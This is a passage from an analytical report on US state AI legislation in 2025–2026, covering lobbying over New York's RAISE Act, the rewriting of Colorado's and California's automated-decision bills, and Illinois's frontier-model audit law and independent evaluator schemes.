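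Of 79 letters to legislators, 73 backed the bill, according to the Public Press. The supportive letters came from AI safety groups, startups, venture firms and independent AI experts. Transformer also lists labour groups and Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters, and cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers favoured the bill. The sponsors relied heavily on evidence from AI developers. When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat (New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*).

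This support may have helped in the legislature, where the bill passed easily, but it had less effect on Hochul. Nothing in the public record suggests that scientists' arguments led anyone to restore or remove a clause during the December talks, which involved only her office and a few legislators.

On 12 December more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children, sent Hochul a letter urging her to sign the bill without changes. The campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organised the letter, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* (Field, 2025). It was probably harder for a governor to dismiss than a letter from a safety group, but the bill dealt only with large-scale disasters and would have done little about the harm a chatbot can do to one child.

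Hochul signed the text as passed, so she technically did what the parents asked. Scoring requests against the signed bill would count theirs as fully met, but doing so three months later would give the opposite result. Claims of victory are no more useful as a measure. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Bores and Gounardes also celebrated. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had told Hochul days earlier not to water the bill down, praised legislators who "stood firm".

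### What the opponents spent

State filings give a clear figure for only one of the groups. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One contract, with J Strategies, included "hyperlocal activation services", meaning recruiting local people to post on social media, sign petitions and contact their communities. The contracts covered AI regulation in general, so only part of the money went on the RAISE Act.

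The network's advertising appears in the technology companies' public ad records but not in the lobbying filings. The network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the act, which users saw more than six million times, and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads that included a form letter to the governor. Transformer puts the network's total for the year at at least $300,000.

Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, but how much each spent on this bill isn't publicly known. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said opponents had spent "millions", but they gave no breakdown, and the documented sums are much smaller.

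The bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul's re-election campaign, including nearly $250,000 at a fundraiser Bores co-hosted in October, about as much as the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts were worth. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, and the investor Ron Conway. A spokesperson for Hochul said donations had no effect on her decisions. Because both sides helped her campaign, the donations alone can't explain the outcome.

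### The universities in the AI Alliance

Four days after the signing, The Verge reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) that universities had been part of the campaign against the bill. Field found that the AI Alliance had been running Facebook and Instagram ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" since 23 November. The ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

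The AI Alliance's corporate members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle. Its academic members include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Notre Dame and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. The universities took part only through this membership, and Field found none that had signed a letter or paid for an ad in its own name.

It is still unclear whether the universities knew about the campaign. Field asked them, but only Northeastern replied, and it did not give a comment in time. Field wrote that they had been "inadvertently" involved, which is plausible but unproven. A university's researchers may join a group like the AI Alliance for its work on data sets and open software while no one in the administration follows its lobbying. The letter of 10 June came from the "AI Alliance Association", and Field describes the Alliance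 as a nonprofit partnered with a trade association, so the universities may have had no vote on the lobbying.

Field also lists some of the universities' links to AI companies. For example, Anthropic provides its Claude model to 50,000 people at Northeastern, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sits on OpenAI's board. These links don't explain much, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the Alliance members that Field names. The bill posed little direct threat to the universities because it exempted academic research, although some of their researchers depend on open models.

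The universities' membership still helped the campaign. The Alliance told legislators that it represented "academic experts" as well as companies, and a reader could easily have taken that to mean the universities had considered the bill and opposed it. There is no evidence that they had, so the letter is better treated as the position of a trade group.

### Did industry write the result?

Gounardes said the sponsors had fought off an attempt by "tech and venture capital" to write their own safety laws. The strongest evidence for his view is that companies asked for something closer to SB 53, and Hochul's draft was SB 53 with minimal changes. California's legislature had weakened SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns, so New York adopted the results of that lobbying along with the wording, for example in the clause on stolen weights.

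But according to Lapowsky's anonymous sources, Hochul's draft also went further than some of the industry wanted, ignoring Tech:NYC's preference for parts of the RAISE Act. The sources disliked the draft, so they had a motive to make Hochul look extreme. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and its requests aren't public, so nobody outside the talks can check them against the result. The claim is still plausible, because an official who replaces a whole bill with another state's law will make some changes that nobody asked for.

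Industry also had reasons to dislike the final law. Berman and Oberfield note that efforts to get 15 days to report incidents failed. Large developers must now fund a regulator with a reputation for toughness, which California doesn't require. Some trade associations had wanted the bill vetoed, but it became law.

Alignment with California better explains most of the text. Gounardes told the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach, and said, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that." Companies spend less on compliance when two states use the same definitions, and Atleson thought a developer that complied with SB 53 would be "most of the way there" in New York. But alignment didn't require Hochul to drop the release ban, because a company can follow both California's disclosure rules and New York's ban. She also accepted differences from California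 on deadlines and fees, so she didn't insist on complete uniformity.

This explanation overlaps with the first, because the lobbyists were asking for uniform rules. Hochul may have wanted them anyway. She had ten days to settle a contentious bill, and another Democratic governor had already signed a law that the largest developers would soon have to obey. Adopting that law would have been an easy choice even without lobbying. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

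President Trump's executive order against state AI laws probably mattered less, since New York's text became stricter in the week after he signed it on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her draft. Hochul then used the order to her advantage, writing that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Copying SB 53 may have looked safer when she sent the draft, because Trump had announced that he would sign the order that week and some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. But copying it didn't guarantee protection, as Davis Wright Tremaine thought that both states' laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

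One person who read the draft thought a super PAC's attack ads against Bores, who was running for Congress, had scared Hochul. The source called this a "gut reaction". The ads began in the same week as the draft, and her office would probably have needed longer than that to decide on a complete rewrite, but the super PAC had announced its campaign against Bores in November.

Industry's influence on the RAISE Act was mostly indirect. Its lobbyists had already shaped SB 53, and in New York they argued for uniformity to a governor who had her own reasons to want it. The veto campaign and the ads may have made Hochul more eager to compromise, but the record contains no evidence that they changed any particular clause. The sponsors also won back the 72-hour deadline in the last ten days, when the pressure was greatest.

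## Laws on automated decisions in Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado enacted the first broad state law on automated decisions. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan spent four years on similar bills, and none reached the governor.

### What Colorado's 2024 act required

SB 24-205 applied to AI used in "consequential decisions", such as decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education, insurance and health care. According to Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, the software's output only had to assist the decision and be able to alter the outcome. The act would therefore have covered a program that ranks job applicants for a manager to choose from.

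Both developers, who build the software, and deployers, the organisations that use it, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) count these among the act's most burdensome requirements.

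Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but expressed reservations in his signing statement. He argued that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He asked legislators to reconsider that before the act took effect in February 2026. He was only partly right, because American employment law, for example, already restricted some practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Opponents now knew that the governor would welcome a weaker law, and they had more than 20 months to seek changes before the act took effect.

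### Two years of delay

Legislators set up a task force to suggest changes to the act. It reported in February 2025 that its members still firmly disagreed on several central provisions, including the duty of care. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, introduced a bill to narrow it that spring and withdrew the bill in May for lack of agreement. In a special session in August, talks broke down over how to divide liability between developers and deployers. Legislators only delayed the act's start date, to 30 June 2026.

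The delay formally favored neither side, but it helped the act's opponents. A law that isn't in force produces no impact assessments, complaints or compliance costs, so legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with little new evidence about the act's costs or benefits. Businesses could keep predicting heavy costs without anyone being able to check their predictions. Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule sometimes defend it to keep rivals from undercutting them, but few in Colorado had reason to.

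In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. A federal court issued a temporary restraining order against it on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser also said he would not enforce the act that summer (Lowenstein Sandler 2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Rodriguez was again a sponsor, and the bill had broad bipartisan support (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

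The lawsuit may have added urgency, but it probably didn't determine most of the new text. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to the report of a bipartisan legislative committee. Polis had urged legislators for two years to revise the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The most likely exception is a provision on diversity, which legislators dropped after the US Justice Department challenged it.

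### What replaced it

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | A duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers | No such duty, though other discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Every year | Not required |
| Role of the software | A substantial factor in the decision | Must "materially influence" the decision |
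| Rights of the person affected | Notice, reasons, correction and appeal | Notice, reasons, correction and human review |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The rights of individuals survived best. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes how they work. A deployer must tell people before it uses the software on them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 businesses get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

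The law firms do not report which group asked for each change, but the dates and the groups' interests suggest some answers. The removal of the duty of care fits an objection that Polis raised on the day he signed the original law. He had founded internet companies before entering politics, so he may have reached that view without lobbying. The new liability rule looks more like a concession to developers. In a discrimination case, developers and deployers are now liable in proportion to their fault, and developers are liable only if the deployer used the software as intended. Technology companies had opposed broader shared liability in the 2025 talks.

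Marmor and colleagues also list special arrangements for health care organisations, insurers and lenders. These most likely came from the industries themselves, which already follow detailed federal rules. Consumer groups kept the rights to an explanation and a review, but lost the duties that would have made businesses look for discrimination before anyone complained.

The lobbying then moved to Attorney General Weiser's office, which is writing the detailed rules. One dispute is over how much the software must influence a decision before the act applies. In October, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a narrower test and a further 12 months after the final rules appear. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"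 at first, and Crenshaw fairly objected that this promise was not binding. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

The start date was still 1 January 2027 as of 20 November, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The xAI case was still pending in October, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended. If the Chamber gets its extra year, the first duties will begin almost two years after the original act's duties were due to begin, and they will be much lighter.

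### California's bills

Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill, AB 2930, covered more kinds of decisions than Colorado's act. Rice and colleagues note that its list included utilities, adoption, voting and criminal sentencing. The Senate narrowed the bill to employment decisions that August, and Bauer-Kahan shelved it at the end of the month.

Its successor, AB 1018, was broad again. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) analysed the bill as it stood in July 2025. That version would require developers to test their systems every year and record whether they were likely to disadvantage particular groups. Deployers would have to tell people about the software before and after a decision, and usually let them opt out. An independent auditor would check developers, as well as deployers whose systems affected more than 6,000 people in three years. Fines could reach $25,000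 per violation. The Service Employees International Union's California branch and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and inequality, sponsored the bill.

By September the register listed about 85 opponents and more than 50 supporters, who were mostly unions and civil rights, consumer and privacy groups. The opponents included technology associations such as TechNet and CCIA, but no frontier developer was listed under its own name. Most of the other opponents use decision software or represent people who do. They included banks, insurers, hospitals, doctors, staffing agencies and a dozen local chambers of commerce. Many of these groups had an obvious stake in the bill, unlike the land title association that opposed SB 1047.

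### The state as a customer

The government of California uses such software too, and would have had to comply with AB 1018. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) collects the cost estimates that the Senate Appropriations Committee received. The state's Justice Department expected to need at most $2.5 million for enforcement, and the Civil Rights Department a little over $2 million a year. Compliance could have cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with as much again for local government and for the courts.

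These large totals are weak evidence. The analysis describes most of them as "unknown", and several came from bodies that opposed the bill. One opponent was the University of California, whose health system expected to pay $42 million at the start and $24 million a year after that. Another was the Judicial Council, which runs the courts. It assumed that the makers of software for assessing defendants would refuse to comply, leaving courts without any such tools.

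The State Controller gave one of the few itemised estimates, $761,000 a year in the long run for what it called a large, complex agency. About 260 agencies would have to spend that much to reach $200 million. Big users such as the university's hospitals could make up some of the difference, so the total is possible but probably too high. The estimates also depended on how each agency read the bill. The prison department reported having no automated decision systems but named four tools that might count. The Department of Finance thought the bill might apply to an AI system it was testing to help analyse bills.

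The Appropriations Committee still approved AB 1018 by 5 votes to 2 on 29 August, despite its estimated cost. The estimates had covered an opt-out right and audits, and by 5 September the bill had lost the opt-out and the audits of deployers. Both cuts saved public agencies money and relieved private businesses of the same requirements. The state's own departments may have influenced these changes more than business lobbyists did, although comparing requests with results would suggest the lobbyists were responsible. In May 2026 the committee did stop a narrower bill, SB 1248, which dealt only with state agencies' use of automated decisions. LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) shows that the committee placed the bill on the suspense file and then held it.

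### Withdrawn, revived and dropped

On 5 September 2025, senators also exempted generative AI and several other things from the bill, and shortened how long businesses had to keep records. A week later, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to the next year. CalMatters reported that this would leave time for talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) gave more weight to technology companies' concerns. The companies' opposition and the risk of a veto were probably both obstacles. Newsom vetoed SB 7, the workplace bill, a month later, so Bauer-Kahan had good reason to doubt that he would sign her much broader bill.

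The bill came back on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended, in a much weaker form.

| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by developers | Yearly, including for unequal effects on groups | Yearly | None |
| Independent audits | Developers and large deployers | Developers | None |
| Right to opt out | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| Explanation after a decision | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | Within 30 days, generally only if the decision was unfavourable |
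| Correction and appeal | Yes | Yes | Generally only if the decision was unfavourable |

This version closely resembled Colorado's replacement act, which Polis had signed three months earlier. Both required explanations of unfavourable decisions within 30 days and included special provisions for health care. Bauer-Kahan may have hoped that businesses would accept in California what they had to do in Colorado anyway.

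At least one opponent, the Orange County Business Council (OCBC), stayed opposed. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) called the changes "meaningful improvements" but objected that the bill would still add state-specific duties and expose businesses to lawsuits. No amendment could have met that objection. Senators amended the bill again on 28 August and prepared it for a final vote on the 30th, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*. The record shows no vote before the session ended the next day, so the bill seems to have died.

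Unions had more success with SB 947, the workplace bill that Newsom signed that September. An employer that relies mainly on software to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the result (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If the worker asks, the employer must also describe the data it used. CalChamber opposed this bill too, calling its definitions overly broad. But SB 947 regulated only employers, so banks, insurers and hospitals did not have to worry about their decisions on customers and patients. Union leaders had also told Newsom that his record on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and Johnson reports that they won on seven. A powerful union was among the sponsors of AB 1018, but the bill never reached the governor, whom unions were best placed to pressure.

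### Were the objections sound?

Businesses complained most persistently about vague definitions. Rice and colleagues found that industry groups feared broad wording would cover calculators and Excel spreadsheets, while civil rights groups feared narrow wording would let a company escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's choice. Neither side liked Colorado's compromise wording, "substantial factor".

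The complaint that the bill would cover calculators was wrong in California, where the existing legal definition excluded them by name. The definition did not exclude spreadsheets, and the State Water Board warned in 2025 that AB 1018 could cover its Excel workbooks. The 2026 text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, added "spreadsheet" to the exclusions. No other change in the bill's history matches a complaint as closely, though both industry and a state agency had made this one. The exclusion may be too broad, since a landlord can score tenants as unfairly in a spreadsheet as in specialised software.

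The argument about small businesses was weaker. CalChamber (2025) warned that the bill would sharply limit the use of automated systems, "including by small businesses". But the July text required audits only of deployers whose systems affected about 2,000 or more people a year, which would have excluded most small firms. Small firms would still have had to notify people and hear appeals, and developers would probably have passed on some of the cost of testing. The Senate's analyses estimated costs only for public bodies, so the cost to small firms is unknown. Crenshaw made a similar complaint about Colorado, where the attorney general's office had published no estimate of what its rules would cost businesses.

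Lenders made the best case that existing law was enough. A coalition that included the California Credit Union League pointed out that federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit and a way to dispute the data. This argument is weaker in areas where nobody has to explain a refusal. The coalition added that appeals would require a type of manual assessment that mortgage lenders had not regularly used for nearly three decades. It wanted an exemption from the whole bill, but Bauer-Kahan agreed to exempt many financial companies only from the developers' duties. Senate staff wrote that she had agreed to this "in response to these concerns", which links the change directly to the coalition's letter.

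### The evidence on bias

Most of the evidence of bias in the Senate's analyses came from news stories, including some about academic research. Staff described an Amazon recruiting tool that had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked women down. They presented it as deployed, though the Reuters story they quoted called it experimental. Amazon's own specialists found the problem by examining the tool's results, so the case supports the bill's testing requirement better than it supports a claim of widespread harm.

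The sponsors wrote that banks' lending models had been twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. They cited a 2021 investigation by the news site The Markup, but it found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants. The Markup had no access to applicants' credit scores, and differences in those scores might explain part of the gap.

Their strongest example was hospital software that underestimated the needs of Black patients. It came from a 2019 study in *Science* led by Ziad Obermeyer, a professor at Berkeley. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. The University of California, which employs Obermeyer and also runs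 hospitals, opposed the bill. Its position probably reflected the hospitals' costs more than its researchers' findings.

Rice and colleagues, whose report the Colorado legislature keeps on its website, also cite research on how a similar law worked in New York City, which requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the others may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, so the study can't show how many broke the law. But it does suggest that a law loses much of its effect if companies can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

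The bias research best supports the testing requirements, which legislators in both states removed. The rights that remain in Colorado help a person correct mistakes in their own file, but bias against a group usually shows only when somebody compares many decisions. Under Colorado's new act, a Black patient whom the hospital software ranked too low could be told truthfully that the ranking reflected low expected costs, and still have no way of knowing that the software had also ranked thousands of other Black patients too low.

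## Outside audits in Illinois and other states in 2026

California legislators removed a yearly audit requirement from SB 53 near the end of their 2025 session. Nine months later, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a frontier-model bill that required yearly audits, with no votes against it in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), no other state had required third-party audits of large frontier developers.

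### What SB 315 requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows California's and New York's laws. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Its definition of a catastrophe matches the one in California's SB 53. Its deadlines for reporting incidents (72 hours, or 24 in an emergency) and its maximum fines ($1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones) match New York's. Only large frontier developers face the fines.

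From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must report incidents, publish basic information about new models and let their safety staff report dangers without retaliation. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor starting in 2028.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who checks each year whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks, public disclosures and honest statements. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. No state agency licenses the auditors or writes rules for them.

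The auditor therefore measures a company mainly against its own promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also points out this limit. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, gave an example in Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. If a company promised to take four steps and took all four, the auditor would confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". SB 1047's auditors would have had the harder job of judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

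### Sixteen days from first text to final vote

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a shell bill, a placeholder that Illinois legislators file to fill in later. It had no AI content until May 2026, but its requirement for third-party audits had already appeared in Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. HB 4705 would also have required child protection plans for chatbots.

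Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill before switching to SB 315. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in months of talks. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in the state capital, took part in the talks, but it isn't public who set the red lines. SB 315 kept the audits and left out the child protection plans.

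Edly-Allen filed the first full text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), on 11 May. On 19 May she filed a second version that changed the audit rules considerably.

| Subject | 11 May | 19 May, and in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Who may audit | Any third party | A firm with demonstrated competence, including experience with specialists in frontier-model safety, and no financial interest in the developer |
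| Auditor's access | Unredacted material as necessary | All material reasonably necessary, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require review on its premises |
| What the report covers | Any instance of noncompliance | Material deviations from the rules, with the reasons for them |
| What the state may see on request | The report, with redactions only where federal law requires them | The report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and other reasons |
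| Federal rules that can replace the state's | No need to include audits | Must include equivalent audits |

Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all asked for amendments. One change can be traced clearly to John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, who complained in committee on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Six days later, the Illinois General Assembly's second amendment added qualifications for auditors. Curran voted for it in committee and became a co-sponsor on 27 May, though he may have been willing to support the bill without the change.

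The other changes could have come from several groups. The extra year helped every large developer, but the emergency agency had to set up the reporting system and may also have wanted more time. The new redaction rule probably matters more than the delay, because developers can now withhold trade secrets from the officials who enforce the law. By contrast, the federal clause keeps the audit requirement in place, since developers can follow a federal rule instead of the state's only if that rule also requires audits.

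The 19 May text also gave developers an exemption for models that unrelated people had modified, but the version that the Senate passed two days later did not. The final law contains a small error that suggests haste. It keeps employees' reports under Section 30 confidential, but the rules on those reports are in Section 20.

| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Senate Executive Committee, first amendment | 13 | 0 |
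| 20 May | Senate Executive Committee, second amendment | 13 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 52 | 5 |
| 26 May | House Executive Committee | 12 | 0 |
| 27 May | Full House | 110 | 0 |

These figures come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House made no amendments. Its closest recorded vote was 66 to 29 to suspend a House rule on 25 May, the day before the committee hearing.

The legislature sent the bill to Pritzker on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and he signed it ten days later. At the signing he said Congress and the president should have passed a similar law, but that many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. He signed the bill unchanged, so he had much less visible effect on it than Kathy Hochul had on New York's RAISE Act.

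### Where the companies stood

Anyone can register a position on an Illinois bill by filing a witness slip before a committee hearing. A slip shows who supports or opposes the bill but not why, so testimony and letters are better evidence of what each group wanted.

OpenAI and Anthropic had started the year on opposite sides of a different bill, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February. It would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. According to Quartz (2026), it covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The bill would have protected a developer that had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The harms included 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction.

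OpenAI backed the bill in April, which PPC Land called a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed it within days. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His description exaggerated the bill's effect, because reckless developers would still have been liable. But the bill would have protected developers who were merely careless, and most lawsuits over accidents allege carelessness.

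Anthropic's position was consistent with its 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which it relied on liability to make companies careful. It also had a competitive reason to oppose a law that would have helped rivals with weaker precautions. OpenAI stood to gain directly from SB 3444 because it already published safety reports and would have received protection in return.

By mid-May both companies supported SB 315, which offers no such protection. The bill's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore that the US should eventually have national standards, but that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In 2024 OpenAI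 had told Scott Wiener to leave national security risks to the federal government.

O'Leary praised rules on safety, transparency, incident reporting and accountability, but didn't mention audits. OpenAI may have accepted the audits as part of a bill it otherwise liked. Anthropic had gone further by supporting HB 4705, which included audits and child protection plans. SB 315 avoids Anthropic's main objection to the audits in SB 1047, because it doesn't let any state agency write binding rules for auditors.

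Ninia Linero, a representative of the trade association TechNet, told the Senate committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The objection was reasonable, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a vague framework had been followed, and the law provides no way to settle the disagreement.

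The Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents more than 1,200 companies, added that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to use. It also complained that the bill didn't address models that other people had modified. It sent its letter on 22 May, one day after the Senate had passed a text without the exemption for those models. The House then passed the bill unanimously without changes.

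Startup groups made a weaker case against audits. Jeremy Kudon heads the American Innovators Network, the coalition that had campaigned against the RAISE Act. He called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but the requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that this is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. That may be true, but a company with that much revenue is unlikely to be short of lawyers.

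His concern about open models was better founded. He warned in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) that companies might stop adapting them for uses such as law and medicine. The law adds together the computing power used for the original training and for later changes, so a startup that modifies a very large open model could arguably count as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish basic information and report incidents, but wouldn't need an audit or face the main fines.

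Academic researchers were much less publicly involved than in the fight over SB 1047. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that audits should be a foundation for stricter rules, but feared that such modest standards might become permanent instead. The main technical evidence came from the companies. Wisor testified that three leading developers had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

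### What disagreement between companies did

Two developers disagreed about whether they should have the legal protection that SB 3444 would have given them both. Developers that would have to pay for audits under SB 315 supported the bill, while associations representing a wider group of companies opposed the audits or wanted the state to wait.

Anthropic's opposition probably hurt SB 3444. Legislators could no longer present the liability shield as something the whole industry needed, and opponents could quote a company that would have benefited from it. But a bill limiting liability for mass deaths would have been hard to defend even if every developer had supported it. Cunningham's actions are better evidence that the two bills could attract the same supporters. He voted for SB 315's second amendment (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate Committee Vote*, 2026) and became a co-sponsor of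 the bill a week later. Nothing public shows that he or OpenAI gave up the liability shield in exchange for something in SB 315.

The support of two large developers helped SB 315 in a more obvious way. Trade associations usually warn that a rule is unworkable or will drive companies out of the state, and legislators have few ways to check. This time, two of the companies that would have to comply said they could accept the bill. TechNet could still say that auditing standards were immature, but it couldn't easily claim to speak for the companies facing the audits.

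When California's legislature removed audits from SB 53 in 2025, no large developer was publicly defending them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill only afterwards. In Illinois, both companies endorsed a text that included audits, and the audits survived. Two cases can't establish a rule, however, and the companies had helped negotiate SB 315 before they endorsed it. Their support may have helped the bill pass, but it may also have been partly a result of concessions they won in private.

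Anthropic's support alone also wasn't enough to save the stricter bill, HB 4705. Edly-Allen left its chatbot provisions out of the version she took to a vote. Legislators seem to have been most confident when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, which gave each company some power over the bill's contents. Disagreement within an industry may help a bill overcome opposition from trade associations, but a bill that depends on developers' approval is unlikely to require much more than they will accept.

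### Evaluators that nobody has to hire

Other states chose a softer approach based on independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that a state recognises as qualified to evaluate AI systems. The non-profit Fathom has been the idea's main promoter. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare the new laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

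| State | What it enacted in 2026 | Must developers get an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Yes |
| California, SB 813 | State recognition of qualified IVOs | No |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | A pilot with up to five IVOs, which assess systems against risk standards set by the state | No general requirement |
| Virginia, HB 797 | A study of whether IVOs would be feasible and useful | No |

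Under California's SB 813, an organisation can apply to the Government Operations Agency for recognition by showing its expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires a developer to buy an evaluation.

As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have encouraged developers to volunteer by giving them a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. This resembled the bargain in SB 3444, except that an outside body would have had to approve the model first. Legal protection would probably persuade more companies to take part, but it would also make a certificate very valuable and so increase the pressure on an evaluator to grant one to a paying client. Kalkar and colleagues mention no such defence in their account of the enacted law.

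Illinois requires audits but doesn't approve the auditors. California has a scheme for approving evaluators, but using them is voluntary. Both schemes should be operating in 2028, and a large developer could then meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an evaluator approved by California. Neither state requires this, so a developer could also choose a less demanding firm.

### Can outside evaluators be independent?

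Kalkar and colleagues support independent evaluation but think states are moving ahead with it faster than they are designing the institutions for it. They work for organisations in the field, including Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in how the market develops. Their criticisms are still specific enough to check against the laws.

They argue that outsiders can catch problems that a company would rather ignore, and that companies have until now assessed their own work. But evaluators need data, logs and access to models, all of which developers control. Developers have limited that access and demanded results very quickly. A developer that pays for an evaluation can also influence what the evaluator tests and publishes.

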